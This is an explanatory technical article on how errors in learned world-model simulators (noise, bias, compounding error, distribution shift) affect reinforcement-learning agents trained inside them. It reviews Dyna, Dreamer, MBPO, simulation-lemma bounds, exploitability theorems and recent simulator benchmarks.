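# How errors in learned simulators affect the reinforcement-learning agents trained inside them

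## How an agent learns inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. Engineers train it on recordings of that environment, which might be a video game, a robot's workbench or a stretch of road. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher numerical score. It practises on the simulator's predictions instead of in the real environment.

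Programmers write the rules of motion and collision in a hand-built simulator. A learned simulator instead relies on a neural network that learns from recordings how things move and collide, and the network learns this imperfectly. Some of its predictions are therefore wrong, and an agent that practises in the simulator learns from them as readily as from the correct ones.

### State, action, reward and return

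A car approaching a pedestrian crossing illustrates the standard vocabulary in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). The state is the information relevant to what happens next. Here, the far side of the crossing is 40 metres ahead, the car is travelling at 10 metres a second, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Every half-second the agent picks an action, such as braking, holding speed or accelerating. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The reward might be 10 for clearing the crossing, −100 for hitting the pedestrian and 0 at every other step. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions, and a rollout is the sequence of states, actions and rewards produced by running it.

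The agent tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), indicates roughly how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, or ten seconds for the car.

With these invented numbers, a car that holds its speed clears the crossing after eight steps, for a return of 10 × 0.95⁸, or about 6.6. A car that stops and waits might need twenty steps, for a return of about 3.6. If p is the probability that the pedestrian steps out in front of a car that does not slow down, the expected return from holding speed is 6.6 − 73p, and waiting is better once p passes about 4%. If real pedestrians step out 10% of the time and simulated ones 1%, holding speed has an expected return of 5.9 in the simulator and −0.7 in reality. The agent will therefore learn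 to hold its speed, even if every other prediction in the simulator is perfect.

### From recordings to a training loop

Gammelli and colleagues' textbook describes a basic method for learning a simulator. Some policy acts in the real environment, and every transition is saved as a record consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. A network is then trained to minimize the squared difference between its predicted next states and the recorded ones.

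Minimising squared error, however, can produce a prediction that matches none of the possible outcomes. If the pedestrian steps forward one metre half the time and otherwise stays put, the prediction with the lowest error puts her half a metre off the kerb. Many simulators therefore predict a probability distribution and draw the next state from it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, did this for a scenario in the video game Doom in which the agent must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. Their simulator mixed several bell curves, so that "the monster fires" and "the monster waits" could remain separate outcomes.

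When the recordings are video, the simulator usually compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and predicts those, which loses some detail. A simulator can be useful for control without reproducing everything, as *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out, but it matters which details are lost. Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor kept the brick pattern on the walls in Doom but lost road tiles that counted towards the score in a racing game.

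Once the simulator exists, the agent trains in a loop. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which runs this loop roughly as follows.

1. Take a state from the recordings: the car, 40 metres out.
2. The policy chooses an action, such as holding speed.
3. The simulator predicts the next state, the reward, and whether the episode has ended.
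4. The predicted state goes back to the policy, which acts again. The rollout continues in this way for 16 steps.
5. A second network, the critic, estimates how much return would have followed after the rollout stopped.
6. The training algorithm makes actions that led to a higher return than the critic expected more likely, and the others less likely. Then the loop starts again from another recorded state.

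DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, about 95% of the return lies beyond the 16 simulated steps, and the critic has to estimate it. Simulator errors can therefore reach the policy through the critic as well as the rollout. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) describes the mechanism. The simulator may produce a state that the real environment never reaches, so no real experience corrects the critic's estimate there, yet the agent revises its estimates for real states towards that estimate.

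### Three ways to combine real and simulated experience

The oldest arrangement mixes real and simulated experience in a single stream, and goes back to Dyna, which Sutton described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). On each pass, Dyna chooses whether to take the next state and reward from the world or from the learned model. Both kinds of experience adjust the policy by the same formula, and real experience also updates the model. Sutton's system learned to cross a small maze while taking k simulated steps for every real one. Setting k to 0 switched off the simulator and left the rest of the agent intact. A modern descendant, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), starts short simulated rollouts from stored real states. About 95% of the data in MBPO's training batches is simulated, according to *Stealing That Free Lunch*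 (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024).

In most of the Dreamer family, the policy learns only from simulated rollouts, but the agent keeps acting in the real environment and the simulator keeps training on the new recordings. This tends to limit how long the simulator's errors last. For example, if simulated pedestrians hardly ever step into the road, the policy learns to drive on without stopping. It then hits pedestrians in the real environment, and the simulator trains on recordings of those collisions. Correcting the simulator this way is harmless in a video game, but on a real road it involves an accident.

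A policy can also train entirely inside a fixed simulator before it acts in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in Doom, with a simulator built from recordings of random play. Dreamer 4, described in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), uses this approach for Minecraft in three phases. First, the simulator learns from video and recorded key presses. The developers then add a network that predicts rewards and a policy that imitates the recorded players. Finally, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on simulated rollouts while the simulator stays frozen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since revised), an overview of the field, reports that the recordings total 2,500 hours and that the last phase needs no real data because the simulator is accurate. Since no new recording can expose an error during that phase, the training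 objective also penalises the policy for moving far from the behaviour it imitated.

### Why train this way

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. According to Aminmansour and colleagues, DQN, an agent that learned Atari games without a learned simulator, used 200 million samples. Collecting that many with a robot arm or a test car would be too expensive, so developers try to make agents learn more from each real trial.

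Simulated steps can also be much quicker. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the second version of Dreamer ran 2,500 simulated trajectories in parallel on one graphics processor because it predicted compressed states without generating images. Newer simulators that generate video may not be as fast. The *Reinforcement Learning* overview describes slower sampling as the tradeoff for Dreamer 4's accuracy, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap say that comparable video models often need many processors to simulate one scene in real time.

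Training in a simulator is also safer. A half-trained policy makes mistakes that can be dangerous, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap give this as a reason to keep it off physical robots until it has improved. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) likewise describes safe and data-efficient robot learning as the promise of learned simulators, and the agent's tendency to exploit their inaccuracies as the main obstacle. The promise and the obstacle are connected, because developers have the fewest recordings of mistakes to train a simulator on in the settings where real mistakes do the most harm.

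### Kinds of error

Random noise differs from one rollout to the next. Ha and Schmidhuber could set the randomness of their Doom simulator with a parameter called temperature. At high settings the fireballs could swerve less predictably than in the real game, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Noise of this sort averages out over many rollouts, though the agent needs more of them to tell a good action from a lucky one. (The example is not a pure one. The extra randomness also made the simulated game harder on average, and the researchers added it on purpose, to make the simulator harder to exploit.)

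Recurring bias does not average out. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the simulator had become stuck in one of its possible outcomes. More practice in that simulator only reinforces the agent's learning that the room is safe. A simulator has the same kind of bias when the pedestrian steps out 1% of the time instead of 10%.

Objects in a learned simulator may vanish or change. The Doom simulator could not track exactly how many monsters were across the room. Fireballs that had begun to form sometimes disappeared when the agent moved in a particular way. The agent learned to move that way, which is an example of model exploitation.

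Another error is to treat an action as if it had no effect. In one version of Dyna, Sutton had the model assume that any action not yet tried in a given state earned no reward and left the state unchanged. That is a sensible placeholder in a maze. But if a driving simulator made the same assumption about hard braking because it had no recordings of it, pressing the brake hard would do nothing in the simulation.

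The last kind of error is a false reward or success signal, which can occur even when the predicted scene is accurate. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues noticed that DreamerV3's randomly initialized reward predictor and critic could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed the start of learning. They fixed this by initializing the final layer of both networks to zero.

### Compounding error and distribution shift

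A simulator that is nearly right about the next half-second can be badly wrong about the next ten seconds, because in a rollout it takes its own predictions as input. Suppose each half-second step wrongly lowers the simulated car's speed by 0.1 metres per second, while the real car's speed stays constant. The simulated car is 5 centimetres behind the real one after one step, 1.8 metres behind after eight, and 10.5 metres behind after twenty, because the speed errors accumulate. If the simulator is a neural network, its predictions also look less and less like the recordings it trained on as they drift, which may make it even less accurate.

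*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests measuring the simulator's error both when it receives the true state at each step and when it runs on its own output. If the second error climbs, the book recommends shortening the rollouts or penalising uncertain ones. Dreamer 4's developers changed the simulator instead. They found that a common training target left subtle flaws that built up frame by frame, so they replaced it. They also add a little noise to the past frames that the simulator receives, which makes it more tolerant of flaws in its own output.

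Distribution shift has a different cause, which is that the policy reaches situations the simulator's training data doesn't cover. If the recordings come from careful drivers who slow down at crossings, they don't show what happens when a car enters one at 15 metres a second with someone in the road. A policy in training may try that, and the simulator then has to extrapolate. *RENEW* (2026) points out that when agents learn from a fixed set of recordings, the simulator is unreliable outside its data, and training will steer the policy towards the unreliable transitions that happen to yield high reward. Developers can't count on the simulator to flag these transitions because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, its stated uncertainty can be low where its predictions are wrong.

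The environment can also change while the policy stays the same. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes changes in the environment from changes in the policy and concludes that coverage depends on both the environments and the actions in the recordings. If snow fell on the approach to the crossing, a simulator trained in summer would be wrong about braking distances even for the most cautious policy. Small changes may be enough to cause errors. In tests of current simulators, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports sharp drops in planning success after mild alterations to the image.

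### Slower learning, worse policies, and how to tell

Simulator errors can slow learning, so that the agent needs more real experience or more computing time to reach a given real return. They can also lower the quality of the final policy, so that real return levels off below what the agent could have reached, however long it trains. The false early rewards in DreamerV3 slowed learning. A helpful simulator can also speed up learning while leaving the final reward nearly the same, as simulated rollouts did in *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025).

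Detecting either harm requires a baseline, usually the same agent without the simulator. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's design is a good example because MBPO without its simulated data is Soft Actor-Critic, an established agent that learns only from real experience. They gave both agents the same settings and compared learning speed and final return separately. Such a comparison measures the simulator's net effect, so an agent that does better with a flawed simulator than with none may still be losing something to the flaws.

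Isolating that loss requires training the same agent, with the same amount of simulated practice, in a better simulator, ideally one that uses the environment's exact rules, and comparing the results. Researchers can use the exact rules in games, where the original program is available, but no exact simulator exists for real roads. If the agent had a competent policy before simulated training, as Dreamer 4 did from imitating human players, comparing that policy with the final one shows whether simulated practice made the agent better or worse, but not how much a more accurate simulator would have added.

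Whichever baseline a study uses, it has to compare returns in the real environment, because an agent can raise its simulated return by exploiting the simulator's errors as well as by getting better at the task. The study also has to run long enough to show whether an agent is learning slowly or has settled on a worse policy.

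## What the mathematics says about simulator error

Noise in a simulator mainly slows learning because it averages out, while bias persists and can lower the quality of the final policy. An agent that searches for the highest simulated return also tends to find policies whose return the simulator overestimates. Several theorems bound the gap between simulated and real return in terms of the simulator's error at each step and the number of steps that matter to the agent.

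### Noise and bias

Suppose an agent compares two policies by running each n times and averaging the returns. If each policy's returns have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For a true difference of Δ to be twice that size, the agent needs n = 8σ²/Δ² rollouts of each policy. With Δ = 1 and σ = 5, that is 200 rollouts. If noise in the simulator doubles σ to 10, the agent needs four times as many, or 800, but with enough rollouts it still identifies the better policy.

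The same relationship holds when an agent builds its model from experience. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) calculated how many visits to a state guarantee accurate estimates of its rewards and transitions. The number grows in proportion to the variance of the rewards.

Running more rollouts reduces the error from noise but not the error from bias. If the simulator's expected return for a policy is off by b, the average of n independent simulated returns has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single return. Suppose one policy has a true expected return of 10 and another 9, but the simulator underestimates only the better one, by 2. After a few noisy rollouts the agent may pick the better policy by luck, but after thousands it will almost certainly pick the worse one.

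Noise averages out only if it leaves the expected return unchanged. Suppose a real car would stop one metre short of a pedestrian crossing, but the simulator shifts its position by two metres, forwards or backwards with equal probability. The simulated position is right on average, but the car ends up on the crossing in half of the rollouts, so the average return is too low. Excess randomness in the predicted states therefore biases the return, as it did in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulator.

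### Picking the best option

Errors that average to zero across policies can still mislead an agent, because it picks the policy with the highest simulated return. Suppose ten policies are equally good in reality, and each one's simulated return is off by a fixed amount drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average of the ten simulated returns is about right, but the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. With 100 policies the figure is about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2. More rollouts don't reduce this overestimate, because each policy's error is fixed.

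If the policies are equally good, an agent that chooses the one scoring highest in the simulator loses no real return and only overestimates how well it will do. It loses real return when the policies differ and a worse one scores highest. Suppose one policy is better than all the others by one standard deviation of the error. It will score below a single rival in the simulator 24% of the time, and below at least one of nine equally good rivals about 66% of the time.

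These figures assume independent errors, but similar policies pass through the same states and share errors. A thousand slight variations on one policy may therefore amount to only a few independent options. Even so, an agent's best simulated return predicts its real return less well when the agent can search more freely.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh also proved a bound on the error in a simulated return, known as the simulation lemma. Their version assumes that every transition probability and expected reward in the model is within α of its true value. The simulated return of any policy is then within ε of its real return if α is at most on the order of (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps and G is the largest return possible in T steps.

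Later work usually measures the simulator's error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If a pedestrian steps out 10% of the time in reality and 1% in the simulator, and the two agree on everything else, the distance is 0.09. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is also the largest possible return. If the simulator predicts rewards exactly, the proof takes four steps.

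1. Let D be the largest gap, over all starting states, between one policy's real and simulated return.
2. In a single step, the simulator puts at most δ of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong state can be worth at most h more or less than the right one, and it comes one step later, so this adds at most γδh to the gap.
3. From the next state onwards the gap is again at most D, which discounting reduces to γD.
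4. Therefore D ≤ γδh + γD, and solving for D gives D ≤ γδh².

If the predicted rewards are also wrong by up to r per step, the limit rises by rh. Errors in the transitions raise it more, in proportion to the square of the horizon, because a wrong transition can occur at every step and each one can affect all of the remaining return.

The standard bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that it assumes that the simulator misplaces another δ of probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions over states. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap remains after each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. Rewards agree within the overlap, and for the rest Lobel and Parr assume the worst case, a reward of 1 in one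 environment and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences limits the total error to h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

With δ = 0.01 and exact rewards, the two limits compare as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Standard limit on the gap | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

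With γ = 0.997, the discount that DreamerV3 uses, and an error of one percentage point per step, the standard limit on the gap in return is more than three times the largest possible return, so it excludes no possible gap. The improved limit still allows a gap of about three-quarters of the largest possible return.

Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because they give an example that reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the simulator, it has a probability δ at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The error acts like an extra discount on future rewards. Errors do less harm when a rollout can recover from them.

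The results so far compare one policy's return in the simulator with its return in reality. Training also involves choosing a policy, and the one that is best in the simulator may not be best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the limit for a single policy, because the simulator can undervalue the policy that is best in reality and overvalue the one the agent chooses. At γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the agent could lose up to 6.4 of a possible 20.

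Total variation distance is a poor fit for many learned simulators because it ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the true state. If a simulator always puts a car 5 centimetres behind its true position, the real and predicted states never coincide, so δ is 1 and the lemma gives no useful limit, even though the error might not affect how well a policy drives. Lobel and Parr mention related work that avoids this problem by assuming that similar states lead to similar outcomes.

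Because δ is the largest error anywhere, a single state that the recordings don't cover can also make the guarantee useless. Kearns and Singh dealt with this by counting a state as known only after the agent had tried every action there often enough. In their model, every transition that leaves the known states leads to an extra state with zero reward. If the known part is exact and no reward is negative, a policy's return in this partial model can't exceed its real return, so the model doesn't make unexplored states look better than they are.

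### Short rollouts from real states

Another way to limit compounding error is to start simulated rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment and stop them after k steps. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) analysed this method before building the MBPO algorithm on it. They showed that the real return is at least the simulated return minus a penalty, which they derived.

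The penalty depends on two quantities. One is ε_m, the simulator's average error in the states that the data-collecting policy visits, which developers can estimate from recordings held back from training. The other is ε_π, the largest distance between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the data-collecting one. For complete simulated rollouts the penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. For k-step rollouts with rewards up to 1, the part of the penalty that depends on k simplifies to

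2h[hγᵏε_π + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)].

The hγᵏε_π part comes from starting rollouts in states that the old policy chose, and it shrinks as rollouts lengthen. The other part, simulator error, grows with every step. Each extra step lowers the first part by at most ε_π and raises the second by ε_m + 2ε_π. Taken literally, the bound therefore implies that the best rollout length is always zero, which means not using the simulator at all, even if it is perfect on the old policy's states (ε_m = 0).

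Janner and colleagues traced this to the assumption that simulator error rises by 2ε_π when the policy changes. They trained simulators on different amounts of data and measured their error as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data. The error rose, but more slowly for simulators trained on more data. If e, the error measured on the new policy's states, replaces ε_m + 2ε_π, another simulated step lowers the penalty as long as e is less than γᵏε_π. A simulator is then worth using if its error is smaller than the change in the policy.

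With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.001 and e = 0.0005, the best rollout length is 69 steps, which lowers the penalty from 20 with no simulated steps to about 17, out of a possible return of 100. If ε_π and e are both ten times larger, the best length is still 69 steps, but the penalty is 169, which exceeds the possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. The formula supports using short rollouts but can't be relied on to choose their length, which Janner and colleagues chose by experiment.

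*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise finds that branching from real states greatly reduces the error in the return. But rollouts can also be too short. If the agent maximises only the reward within the rollout, shrinking the rollout to nothing produces a policy that doesn't account for later rewards. Adding a critic that estimates the later return avoids this but introduces the critic's own errors.

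### A shorter horizon when data are scarce

Instead of shortening the rollouts, developers can shorten the horizon itself by training with a lower discount factor than the real task calls for. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied simulators built from n samples of every action in every state. If the real task has horizon h* and the agent plans with a shorter horizon h, the real return it loses is, with high probability, at most

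(h* − h) + 2h²√(L/2n),

again with rewards up to 1. The difference h* − h is the cost of ignoring distant rewards. The rest is the cost of sampling error, which grows with the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. L is the logarithm of a number that grows with the count of policies that could be optimal at horizon h, for some set of transition probabilities.

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transitions are. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal for some transitions. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal. A longer horizon therefore gives the agent more policies to choose from, and more chances to choose one that looks good only because of sampling error.

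Jiang and colleagues saw this in small random problems where the agent knew the rewards exactly and had only 2 to 20 samples of each transition. Lengthening the planning horizon steadily improved the return in the estimated simulator. The real return improved at first and then declined, and the decline began at a longer horizon when the simulator had more data.

In another experiment, the true discount factor was 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps, and the recordings consisted of 5 to 50 short trajectories. The best discount factor for planning averaged at most about 0.65, a horizon of under three steps. Such a short horizon probably worked because these problems had only ten states with random connections, so an action soon stopped mattering. An agent that looked three steps ahead would fail in a maze whose only reward was thirty steps away.

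### When a simulator reverses the ranking of two policies

To choose well between two policies, an agent only has to know which is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this comparison to define model exploitation. A simulator and a real environment are exploitable if some policy earns more than another in the simulator but less than it in reality. The car approaching the crossing is an example, since holding speed earned more than waiting in the simulator but less in reality.

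The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable in problems with finitely many states and actions. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means that at least one policy stays in the set after any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. One example is the set of all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities.

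At any such policy, one small change to the action probabilities raises the real return fastest, and a possibly different one raises the simulated return fastest. If the two changes point in different directions, a third change raises one return and lowers the other. A small step in that third direction and a small step the opposite way give two policies, one with the higher real return and the other with the higher simulated return.

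The simulator can avoid reversing any pair of policies only if the two directions match throughout the open subset. The return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement in a small region extends everywhere. The simulator would then have to rank all policies exactly as they rank in reality. Any other simulator reverses at least one pair, unless all policies earn the same return in the simulator or in reality.

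The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

The definition adapts one that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score under a flawed reward function by doing badly at the intended task. In model exploitation, the transitions are wrong instead of the reward. The paper proves that any reversal caused by wrong transitions could also arise from some wrong reward function in the true environment. The converse is false. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and each policy takes the same action in every state, wrong transitions can't change the ranking, but a wrong reward can still reverse it.

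The mathematics also differs from that of reward hacking, because a policy's return is a linear function of the rewards but not of the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies has some flawed but informative reward function that doesn't reverse the true ranking of any two policies on the list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee has no counterpart for transitions, and describes exploitation as persisting even in finite policy sets.

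The counterexample behind that description has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, one at some steps and one never. Every simulator, however inaccurate, ranks the three correctly. The guarantee fails because no simulator in this task can disagree with reality about the ranking, even harmlessly. Transition errors can reverse the ranking in some finite sets of policies, as at the crossing, but not in others. The paper leaves open which conditions separate the two cases.

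### The safe horizon

Since some reversal nearly always exists, the paper also covers how large it can be. Under its relaxed definition, a simulator is ε-exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order and the gap between them is larger than ε both in the simulator and in reality.

Lobel and Parr's limit then gives a guarantee. Suppose no policy's simulated return is wrong by more than some amount B. For two policies to swap places with gaps above ε on both sides, their combined error must exceed 2ε, so B must exceed ε. Setting Lobel and Parr's formula for B equal to ε and rearranging gives (h−1)(h−ε) = ε/δ. The solution is the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which every simulator with error δ is free of reversals larger than ε:

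H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of ε = 1, this reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps for a simulator with δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for one with δ = 0.0001, so making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold. At the stricter tolerance of 0.1, the same two simulators have safe horizons of about 4 and 32 steps. For a horizon of 333 steps, as in DreamerV3, δ would have to be about 1 in 110,000 to meet a tolerance of 1.

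The tolerance is relative to the range of rewards, so a tolerance of 1 equals the difference between the best and worst reward in a single step. If rewards run from −100 for a collision to 10 for a clear crossing, a tolerance of 1 is 110 points of return, far more than the few points that separated holding speed from waiting. Tasks with rare but very large penalties, such as driving, therefore need a much smaller ε.

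The formula is exact in the sense that, at horizons longer than H, some simulator with error δ has a reversal larger than ε. The paper's example has one state that gives a reward of 1 per step and another that gives no reward and has no exit. In reality, the first action is safe and the second has probability δ of leading to the zero-reward state. The simulator swaps the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, the safe policy earns 100 and the risky one about 50, and the simulator reverses these figures.

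Shortening the planning horizon to fit within H does not make a long task safe, because the guarantee then covers only the ranking of policies by short-term return, while the task still depends on long-term return. The difference is the loss that Jiang and colleagues express as h* − h. Using 16-step rollouts also does not keep an agent such as DreamerV3 within a 16-step safe horizon, because its critic also counts the return after the rollout.

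### How much the exploitation results establish

The inevitability theorem shows that two wrongly ranked policies exist, but not that a learning algorithm will encounter them or that the difference between them is large enough to matter. The step used to construct the pair in the proof may be arbitrarily small, so the two policies can be almost identical in behaviour and return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* itself says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern.

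The safe horizon has the opposite weakness because it assumes the worst case. The paper compares its limits with actual reversals in a problem with three states, a discount of 0.9 and a largest possible return of 10. The comparison covers only policies whose action probabilities are the same in every state.

| Transition error δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
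| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The simulator with δ = 0.14 is the real environment with extra randomness mixed in evenly, and it ranks all of these policies correctly. The one with δ = 0.81 has a larger transition error than the one with δ = 0.64 but a much smaller reversal, so transition error can be a poor predictor of reversal size. The researchers found these two by searching through random simulators for ones that reverse a ranking, so the table doesn't show how common reversals are.

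The theory also assumes simpler conditions than those in the simulators developers train. It covers environments with finite sets of states and actions, where the agent sees the full state, and the paper leaves continuous and partly hidden environments to future work. The theorem requires the policy set to contain an open subset, and a neural network's policies may not meet that condition. A network usually has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible situations, so it can't vary its action probabilities independently in each one. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that reversals occur in such networks. They are still likely under the argument about directions, because avoiding them would require the real and simulated returns to improve in the same direction at every setting of the weights.

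Training moves towards policies with high simulated return, which are often overvalued because of the selection effect. Reversals may therefore matter more in training than a random check of policy pairs would suggest. How much more depends on the algorithm, the recordings and whether the agent keeps collecting real experience, none of which are included in the theorem.

### Errors that do not affect decisions

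Many prediction errors have no effect on an agent's choices. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formalizes this observation. Agents commonly evaluate a policy with Bellman updates, which replace the estimated value of a state with the expected immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates if they produce the same updates, even if their other predictions differ.

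In the exact form of the simulation lemma, given in Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning theory, the transition error is multiplied by the value of the states it leads to. If the simulator moves probability from one state to another of equal value, the error in return is zero. Suppose the simulator always gives a pedestrian at a crossing a red coat when the real one is blue. The total variation distance between the simulated and real transitions is 1, the largest possible, but the returns are exactly right as long as the policy ignores coats. A much smaller error in the probability that she steps into the road can reverse the agent's decision.

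A model with limited capacity may therefore do better to leave out some parts of the environment. Grimm argues that value equivalence can lead to simpler models without a loss of performance, and that it helps explain the success of MuZero, an agent that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that conventional training methods may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment because they ignore how the agent will use the model.

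Value equivalence is compatible with the inevitability theorem. A simulator that gives every policy its correct return also ranks every pair correctly, which is the exception in the theorem. If the returns are only approximately right, reversals can exist, but they must be small. The argument behind the safe horizon applies to any limit on the error in return, however large δ is. If every simulated return is within 0.1 of the real one, the simulator cannot reverse the order of two policies whose returns differ by more than 0.1 both in simulation and in reality.

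Value equivalence holds only for particular policies and value estimates, and a developer doesn't know in advance which policies training will produce. A simulator that is wrong about hard braking can be value equivalent for policies that never brake hard, but not for one that does. The larger the sets of policies and value estimates, the fewer models qualify, and a model that gave correct updates for every value estimate would need exactly the right transition probabilities.

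## How inconsistent current simulators are when tested directly

Current robot simulators usually predict the motion of the robot's arm well but poorly predict the motion of the objects it handles. Their predictions get worse over longer rollouts, and they often show an action succeeding when it fails in reality. The tests behind these findings compare a simulator's predictions with known outcomes. Because nobody trains a policy in the simulator during these tests, they can't show whether its errors would harm one.

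### Replaying real robot actions

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests simulators against recordings of two kinds of robot, and of human hands, picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. It gives each simulator the first camera image and the recorded actions, then compares the predicted video with the real one. Most of the 335 recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts in a row. In those that people made, about 40% of the attempts fail, so a simulator can't do well by always predicting success.

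The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of three others. For the first, a model that reads images and text judges whether each attempt ends in the right physical state, such as the fruit being in the gripper. The second measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths, and the third measures how faithful the picture is in the area around them. When 119 people compared pairs of predictions, they agreed with the benchmark's scores in 88% to 93% of cases.

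The researchers tested seven simulators. They tested five of these on the AgiBot G2 robot, after adapting them with 1,779 recordings of the same four tasks.

| Simulator | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording | Correct outcomes, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 33.43 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 38.31 |
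| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 42.06 |

GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage on this robot because its developers had already trained it on the similar AgiBot G1. In the first 30 seconds, it led the next-best simulator by about 20 points on this robot but by only about 7 on the other.

All seven simulators predicted the motion of the arm or hand better than that of the object. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the handled object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The object is harder to predict because its path depends on grip, friction and contact, while the arm's path follows almost directly from its commands. In one prediction, the arm stayed close to its real path, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open. Rewards in tasks like these usually depend on what happens to the object, so an agent could learn the wrong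 behavior from a rollout in which the robot moves correctly.

Two-minute predictions are a harsher test than many training methods require. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 86.1 over the first ten seconds, and a simulator that drifts after a minute may still be useful for short rollouts. But the test is lenient in another respect, because the actions are fixed in advance and an early mistake in the simulated video can't change what the robot does next.

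### When a policy reacts to the simulator

In a closed loop, a policy chooses each action based on the simulator's last prediction. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the simulators of five agents this way: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They trained each agent on Pong, a table-tennis video game, and then froze its simulator. They replaced the agent's own policy with one that had learned in the real game and ran rollouts of 512 steps.

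All five simulators broke the rules of the game. The ball vanished in DreamerV3, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND. TWISTER's ball and paddle collided in impossible ways, Simulus's ball reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's paddle did not respond to the player's actions. The researchers looked for errors by eye and published typical examples, so how often each error occurs is unknown.

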